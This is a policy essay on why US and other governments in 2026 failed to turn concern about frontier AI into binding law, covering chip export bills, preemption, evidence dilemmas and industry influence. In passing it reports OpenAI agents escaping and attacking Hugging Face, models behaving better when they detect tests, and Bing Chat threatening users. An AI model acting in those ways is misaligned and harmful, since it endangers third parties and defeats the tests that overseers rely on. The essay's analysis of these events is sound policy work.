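In 2026, restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China got further in Congress than any frontier safety bill. In December 2025 the administration had agreed to let Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped.

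Members of both parties objected. Their case grew stronger in the autumn after reports that US officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, of working for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Legislators then worked to add parts of four chip bills to the annual defence bill. One of the four bills, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. Johnson and Jeffries, who had disagreed about AI regulation in September, both supported adding chip restrictions.

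Rivalry with China was the reason to act here, although it usually makes legislators reluctant to regulate American AI companies. Exports are also a federal matter, so state laws were not in dispute. The Commerce Department already licenses chip sales, so Congress could tighten an existing system without first agreeing on a new regulator or on how to measure a model's dangers.

The defence bill helped because Congress passes one every year. But supporters of preemption had tried to attach it to the defence bill in December 2025, and to the budget bill before that, and failed both times. Attaching a measure to a bill that Congress has to pass can help when leaders of both parties already want the measure, but it doesn't make them agree. It also makes a veto politically riskier. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020 over other provisions, and Congress overrode him.

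The chip restrictions had not become law by the start of December 2026. Legislators were still circulating new drafts, according to Lau and colleagues. In November, the Commerce Department had closed one loophole itself with a rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centers.

On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits. Among other things, it would have federal energy regulators protect households from higher electricity costs caused by data centers. Here too, senators could support that protection without deciding how dangerous AI is.

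### The position in December 2026

AP reported in early December that members of Congress still had no clear consensus on which ideas a federal law should include. They were discussing safety standards, continuous outside evaluation, mandatory incident reports and a kill switch. They also hadn't agreed on whether federal rules should replace state ones.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, but the partnership behind it was weakening. Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would no longer override state laws stricter than the federal one, only weaker ones. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

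The new version addresses the main complaint from Trahan's own party, but the bargain attracted Republicans because it offered a single national standard. If she keeps the federal standard as a minimum, companies would still have to follow any stricter state law, and she would need at least four Republican senators, and probably a president, willing to accept that.

Supporters of regulation still saw reasons for hope. Nat Purser, whose institute promotes AI audits, thought that public interest and the new state laws had created "real dealmaking potential" for 2027. A group called Irreplaceable had just begun a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argued that a pause would give Congress enough time to write a good law, though Congress would have to pass the pause first.

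## Why agreement that action is urgent does not settle the measure

Congress is the last of seven cases in which officials tried to turn concern about frontier AI into policy. Two produced laws that bind frontier developers, the EU AI Act and California's SB 53. The table shows where each case stood in early December 2026.

| Case | What officials agreed | What divided them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
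| US Senate forums, 2023–24 | Government has a role in regulating AI | Licensing or lighter rules; a new agency or existing committees | A roadmap, and no frontier safety law |
| Summits and US–China talks, 2023–26 | The most capable models could cause catastrophic harm | Whether a UN body or each state should set rules; safety or growth | Four non-binding declarations, a dialogue and an incident channel |
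| EU AI Act, 2021–26 | Powerful general-purpose models need some rules | Binding duties or self-regulation | A binding law, with fines available since August 2026 |
| California, 2024–25 | Developers need safety protocols, and the state may act alone | Whether to forbid unreasonably risky releases; which models to cover | A veto, then a binding transparency law |
| United Kingdom, 2024–26 | The makers of the most powerful models need binding rules | When to legislate, and whether to add copyright | No bill; a clause on cyber incidents before Parliament |
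| White House, 2023–26 | Frontier models can threaten national security | Compulsory reports or voluntary tests; which agency should test | Trump revoked Biden's reporting rule and introduced voluntary testing and an accord |
| US Congress, 2025–26 | Many members of both parties want federal rules | Preemption; audits, shutdown powers or a ban | No frontier safety law, and no preemption |

These results have six common explanations. Several can be true at once, and seven cases are too few to measure how much each one matters. But an explanation should also fit the two successes, in Brussels and Sacramento, because most of the supposed obstacles were present there too.

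### Officials know too little

If ignorance were the main obstacle, the officials who had studied AI longest would agree on what to do, and the governments with the most expertise would legislate first. Some cases fit this explanation. Most senators were new to the subject in 2023, and the forums ended with a list of questions for committees. In Britain, the most detailed cross-party plan came from MPs who had spent months hearing evidence.

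Even well-informed officials have often disagreed about what to do. Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu led the same House task force in 2024, so they heard much the same evidence. In July 2026 they introduced different bills on the same day, and each bill would let a different department shut down a dangerous model. Britain has a large testing institute but no frontier AI law, while the EU has a law but only about 40 people working on AI safety.

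Expertise can't settle how much risk is acceptable. An engineer may be able to show that a safeguard fails once in 10,000 attempts, but not whether that is good enough. Nathan and Hyams cite research on science policymakers who treat choices about values as technical questions, and so avoid responsibility for those choices.

Whose proposals officials adopt may depend on who knows the most about the technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that an industry is more likely to dominate its regulators when technology changes quickly, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. Officials who can't design a test for dangerous abilities have to get one from someone else, and the developers have the most experience with testing.

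### They mean different risks

Officials who fear different things want different rules. For example, one of the two licensing plans that senators published in 2023 and 2024 covered police facial recognition, while the other dealt only with threats such as biological weapons. Zoe Lofgren, the California Democrat, opposed SB 1047 partly because it did little about discrimination and misinformation.

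Jacobson and colleagues note that how people define a problem shapes which institutions they think should have a say in solving it. For example, an official who fears hacking may want the NSA to test models, while one who fears unfair hiring may prefer a civil rights agency.

The risk that officials fear most can change which models a rule should cover. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of the same name, says that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards. Officials who fear an engineered pathogen might want to start with those tools, but a rule that covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations would probably miss nearly all of them.

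People who share a fear about AI can still favor different measures. Erin Houchin and Bernie Sanders both cited the escape of OpenAI's agents, but Houchin asked for audits and Sanders asked for a ban. People who work on catastrophic risk full time also disagree. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, describe a dispute between safety advocates who want to convince developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities and others who want to make sure that the most responsible developers stay in the lead. The two groups would disagree about whether a careful company should stop.

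Disagreement about which risks matter can also help a law pass. The AI Act covers both biased hiring software and loss of control, so a member of the European Parliament who cared about only one of them still had a reason to vote for it. But each part of such a broad law needs its own standards and staff, and the EU has already had to postpone some parts of the Act.

### The evidence is incomplete

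*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Testing shows how a legislature can err by acting too early or by waiting too long. Suppose a legislature had written fixed tests into law in 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly tell tests from real use, so a model might pass those tests only because it behaves better when it detects one. A legislature that waited would have avoided this mistake, but it would have had no rules in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

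David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, officials can still change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time they understand the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Open models are an extreme case, because nobody can recall them after release.

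Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. The EU's compute threshold fits this advice because the Commission can change it without a new law. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) mentions two other approaches that might help. Some frameworks require specific precautions when new evidence of a risk appears. Others require the developer to provide evidence of safety before releasing a model. This second approach shifts the burden of uncertainty to the developer, who has to wait if the tests are inconclusive.

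The events of 2026 prompted some action but did not bring officials to agree on a measure, which suggests that a lack of evidence is not the main reason they disagree. Trump's officials began drafting a testing order after Anthropic announced Mythos, and Newsom asked for stricter proposals after the Hugging Face attack. In Congress, members used the same attack to argue for audits, shutdown powers and a ban. The attack may still lead to a law, since less than five months had passed by early December, which isn't long for Congress. The EU had passed its law two years before the attack.

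In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object that demanding more evidence can itself favour delay. They argue that the existing evidence is biased, partly because much AI research comes from companies that regulation would affect, and companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on its Bing Chat threatening some users in 2023. Researchers also tend to neglect harms that are difficult to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens.

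Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to put off regulation. Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess who wrote three statements that are hard to tell apart, each saying there was too little evidence to act. One came from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from the letter in which Lofgren and other members of Congress asked Newsom to veto SB 1047.

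This resemblance is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who honestly doubt a risk can use the same words as people who are paid to deny it. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas in 2024 no frontier model had caused mass casualties.

Casper and colleagues are more persuasive about the remedy. They list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study AI's risks, and find that the US, the UK, the EU, China and three other countries all have substantial room to do more. Officials who think the evidence is too thin to justify licensing have a good reason to support rules that make companies produce evidence. An official who cites a lack of evidence against both kinds of rule probably has another objection.

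A call for evidence can also lead to a law. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 others asked for strong evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. They call the article's goals too vague and complain that five of its authors didn't disclose ties to companies. But in their 2025 report for California, Bommasani and colleagues used the evidence dilemma to argue for disclosure and incident reports. Three months later, Newsom signed a law requiring both.

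### They fear losing to China or losing growth

One would expect officials with this fear to reject rules that slow their own developers and accept rules that mainly hurt a rival. Congress has behaved this way, since restrictions on selling chips to China have advanced further than any frontier safety bill. Two of the three governments that resisted the EU's rules for AI models had promising AI companies of their own. British ministers worried about investment and quick access to foreign models.

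Companies encourage this way of thinking. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received 10,068 comments. For *The People Have Spoken* (2025), Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka read 45 of the comments closely and used a language model to classify all of them. Companies emphasized American leadership, national security and innovation, and generally wanted little regulation. Civil society groups emphasized trust, civil liberties and protection from harm.

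The plan published that July made American dominance its main aim, but the companies' comments may not have been the reason. Trump had ordered officials to remove barriers to American leadership in AI before anyone commented.

California is the clearest exception. It has more leading AI companies than anywhere else, so it has the most to lose, yet it passed a safety law. Congress also failed to provide the $32 billion for innovation that Schumer's group recommended in 2024, even though it would have helped American companies compete.

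How much a rule would help China depends on the rule. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and the government holds each new model for a 30-day review before release. If the developers keep working on the next model during the review, the delays don't add up, so the American lead in released models falls once, from eight months to about seven. If they paused all work for a year and Chinese developers didn't, they would end up four months behind. Officials who worry about China can therefore reject a pause and accept a review without contradicting themselves.

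Many of them reject both, and the best reason to do so is that light rules tend to become strict ones. California gives this political prediction some support. A year after signing a law that mainly requires disclosure, Newsom raised the possibility of a kill switch that the government could verify.

### They dispute who should decide

If disputes over authority were the main problem, officials would succeed where one body clearly had the power to act. The EU's AI Act fits that pattern, because no single government could veto it. The summits fit too, because any government could refuse to sign. In Congress, members who otherwise wanted similar rules disagreed over whether federal law should override state laws, and the White House couldn't settle which agency should test models.

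A clear decision-maker may make a law easier to pass, but somebody still has to want the law. Britain's government introduced no frontier AI bill even though it had a large majority.

A sceptic would say that arguments about authority are really arguments about how strict the rules should be. In 2026, rival political groups spent heavily on congressional elections, and a central dispute between them was whether federal rules should override state laws, according to a TechCrunch article summarised in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Groups that wanted light regulation preferred a single federal system, while those that wanted stronger safeguards defended the states' authority. Each side preferred the level of government more likely to give it the rules it wanted. If Congress were about to pass a licensing law, some groups might reverse their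 position on federal override.

That explains the behaviour of lobbyists better than that of some officials. Several Republicans opposed preemption because they value states' rights, and Colorado's Democratic governor wanted a federal framework in place of his state's law. In Florida, the main group favouring light regulation spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the governorship. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, Donalds then supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

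### Industry influences the choice

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry comes to dominate the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the idea, thought that regulation is usually "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. If companies had captured AI policy, officials would pass no rules, weak rules, or rules that suit the companies already in the lead.

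*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts on AI policy. Fifteen said that companies exert influence by setting the agenda, or affecting what officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academics, and nine the management of information. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane et al., 2026) maps the same kind of influence. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* lists some of the findings, including former policymakers who went to work for major AI companies, large political donations, and officials who own shares in companies they regulate. These studies identify ways companies could influence a law but don't measure how much any particular law changed as a result.

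Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested one theory of regulatory capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical information. They collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each one cited. Businesses supplied less evidence than others in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources.

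This is good evidence against capture through written comments alone, as Tran and colleagues conclude. But a company that can meet a minister in private has less need to cite research in a public comment. The number of sources in a comment also doesn't show how much an agency relied on it. In a study of 854 federal rules that Tran and colleagues mention, about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

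The two largest election spending networks in the 2026 midterms were on opposite sides, and both received money from the AI industry. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers | Investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, among others | Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
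| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races not yet called | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Other counts are lower because they cover shorter periods or fewer kinds of spending. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* reports a CNBC analysis of official filings up to 20 October, which found about $78.5 million in spending, 74% of it on primaries. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

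Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, so its higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence. The most expensive contest was over Bores, who wrote New York's frontier AI law and was running for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but he lost by 39% to 35%. His defeat may still discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar laws. It also hurt Leading the Future, because Brockman cancelled a further $25 million donation after OpenAI's employees protested.

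Individual donors spent far more than either network. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans. Such donors have many interests besides AI safety, so this money should not all be counted as spending against frontier AI rules. Public opinion also limits what money can achieve. In the CNBC survey, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause developing advanced AI until Congress passes relevant rules.

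The industry explanation fits the California case best, because legislators removed compulsory audits and cut SB 53's maximum penalty after companies objected. It doesn't fit the defeats of preemption, which much of the industry wanted. The industry was also divided. Carvão and colleagues found that Anthropic, which supported SB 53, was almost the only large technology company that stressed safety. Tran and colleagues point out that a law that suits a company isn't proof of capture, because officials may have had their own reasons for preferring it.

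The risk of capture can also be an argument against creating a regulator at all. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that AI developers could gain power over a central regulator, and that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, media companies, health care and education. Any of these groups might press a regulator to hold AI back to protect itself. The risk is real, but private auditors could be captured even more easily if they depend on developers for their fees.

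### How a majority for action can end with no law

Influence is more effective at blocking a law than at passing one, because a bill has to clear every stage and its opponents can defeat it at any of them. But even without lobbying or a filibuster, legislators who want a law can fail to pass one.

Imagine a legislature of 100 members with three options: licensing, a transparency law that preempts state laws, and no law.

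| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Licensing | No law | Transparency with preemption |
| 35 | Transparency with preemption | No law | Licensing |
| 25 | No law | Either | Either |

The first group would rather have no federal law than one that preempts state laws, because without preemption, strict state laws would stay in force. The second group thinks licensing would do more harm than leaving things as they are.

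Seventy-five of the 100 members want a new law, but neither proposal passes. If the legislature votes on licensing, only the first group supports it, and it fails by 60 to 40. If the legislature votes on transparency with preemption, only the second group supports it, and it fails by 65 to 35. The legislature passes nothing either way, although only 25 members rank that outcome first. Everyone has voted sincerely, and all 75 can truthfully tell voters that they tried to act.

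Suppose somebody proposes a transparency law that leaves stronger state laws in place. If both larger groups prefer it to no law, it passes by 75 to 25. If ten of its supporters then leave, perhaps because companies or party leaders have persuaded them, it still has a majority of 65 to 35, which is enough to overcome a filibuster. But overriding a veto takes two-thirds, or 67 of the 100 votes, so a president who opposes the bill can stop it if more than eight supporters leave.

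The compromise depends largely on the second group accepting it, and its members may have supported transparency only to get a single national standard. For them, a federal law that leaves state laws in place could be worse than no law, because companies would have one more set of rules to follow. Lori Trahan faces this problem with her new version of the FRONTIER Act.

The example also leaves out how strongly members feel. A legislator who mildly prefers a law may not spend months working for it, while one who sees it as a threat will spend months fighting it. Real legislators also bargain, trade votes on other subjects and pretend to dislike a compromise to get a better one. Committee chairs and party leaders decide which options reach a vote, so a bill with 75 supporters may never get one. "No law" may also become less attractive to companies as more states pass their own rules.

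### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

The compromise in the example works because members don't have to agree on why they support it. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, two AI policy researchers, proposed something similar in their 2021 article *Bridging the gap*. They were concerned about a division between scholars who worked on present harms, such as discrimination, and those who worked on long-term dangers from more advanced AI. They suggested that the two groups could cooperate on particular policies that served both, while still disagreeing about what mattered most.

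Stix and Maas call this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. His example was the protection of endangered species. One person may support it out of duty to nature, another to keep ecosystems stable, and a third because a rare plant might yield a medicine. They can all vote for the same law without agreeing on which reason is right.

Their proposal was for researchers, but it suits legislators too. A duty to report serious AI incidents could attract legislators who fear loss of control, those who worry about hospitals' computer systems, and those who doubt both dangers but want better evidence. Even a sceptic of regulation might accept it as an alternative to licensing. SB 53 had some of this appeal, since Anthropic wanted its rivals to keep up their safety work and Newsom wanted a law that wouldn't hold back innovation.

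The main objection is that a vague agreement can postpone the hard choice. Sunstein also described agreements in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. The Bletchley declaration was an agreement of this kind, because it left each government to choose its own policies. Stix and Maas's proposal instead requires agreement on a specific measure among people who disagree about the reasons for it.

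Even a specific measure can leave open the hardest question, which is how much risk to accept. The EU's code of practice, for example, leaves that decision to each developer. The Commission may have to settle the question when it first tries to fine a company whose limit it considers too high. People who supported the law for different reasons may then want different answers. Jacobson and colleagues saw a similar pattern among state legislators, whose early agreement turned into disputes once stronger rules were under consideration.

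Waiting can still be sensible if officials learn something in the meantime, for example from incident reports. A law could also set a date for the next decision, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does. But a deadline is useful only if somebody has the power to act when it arrives, and the target date for the Seoul thresholds passed without any result.
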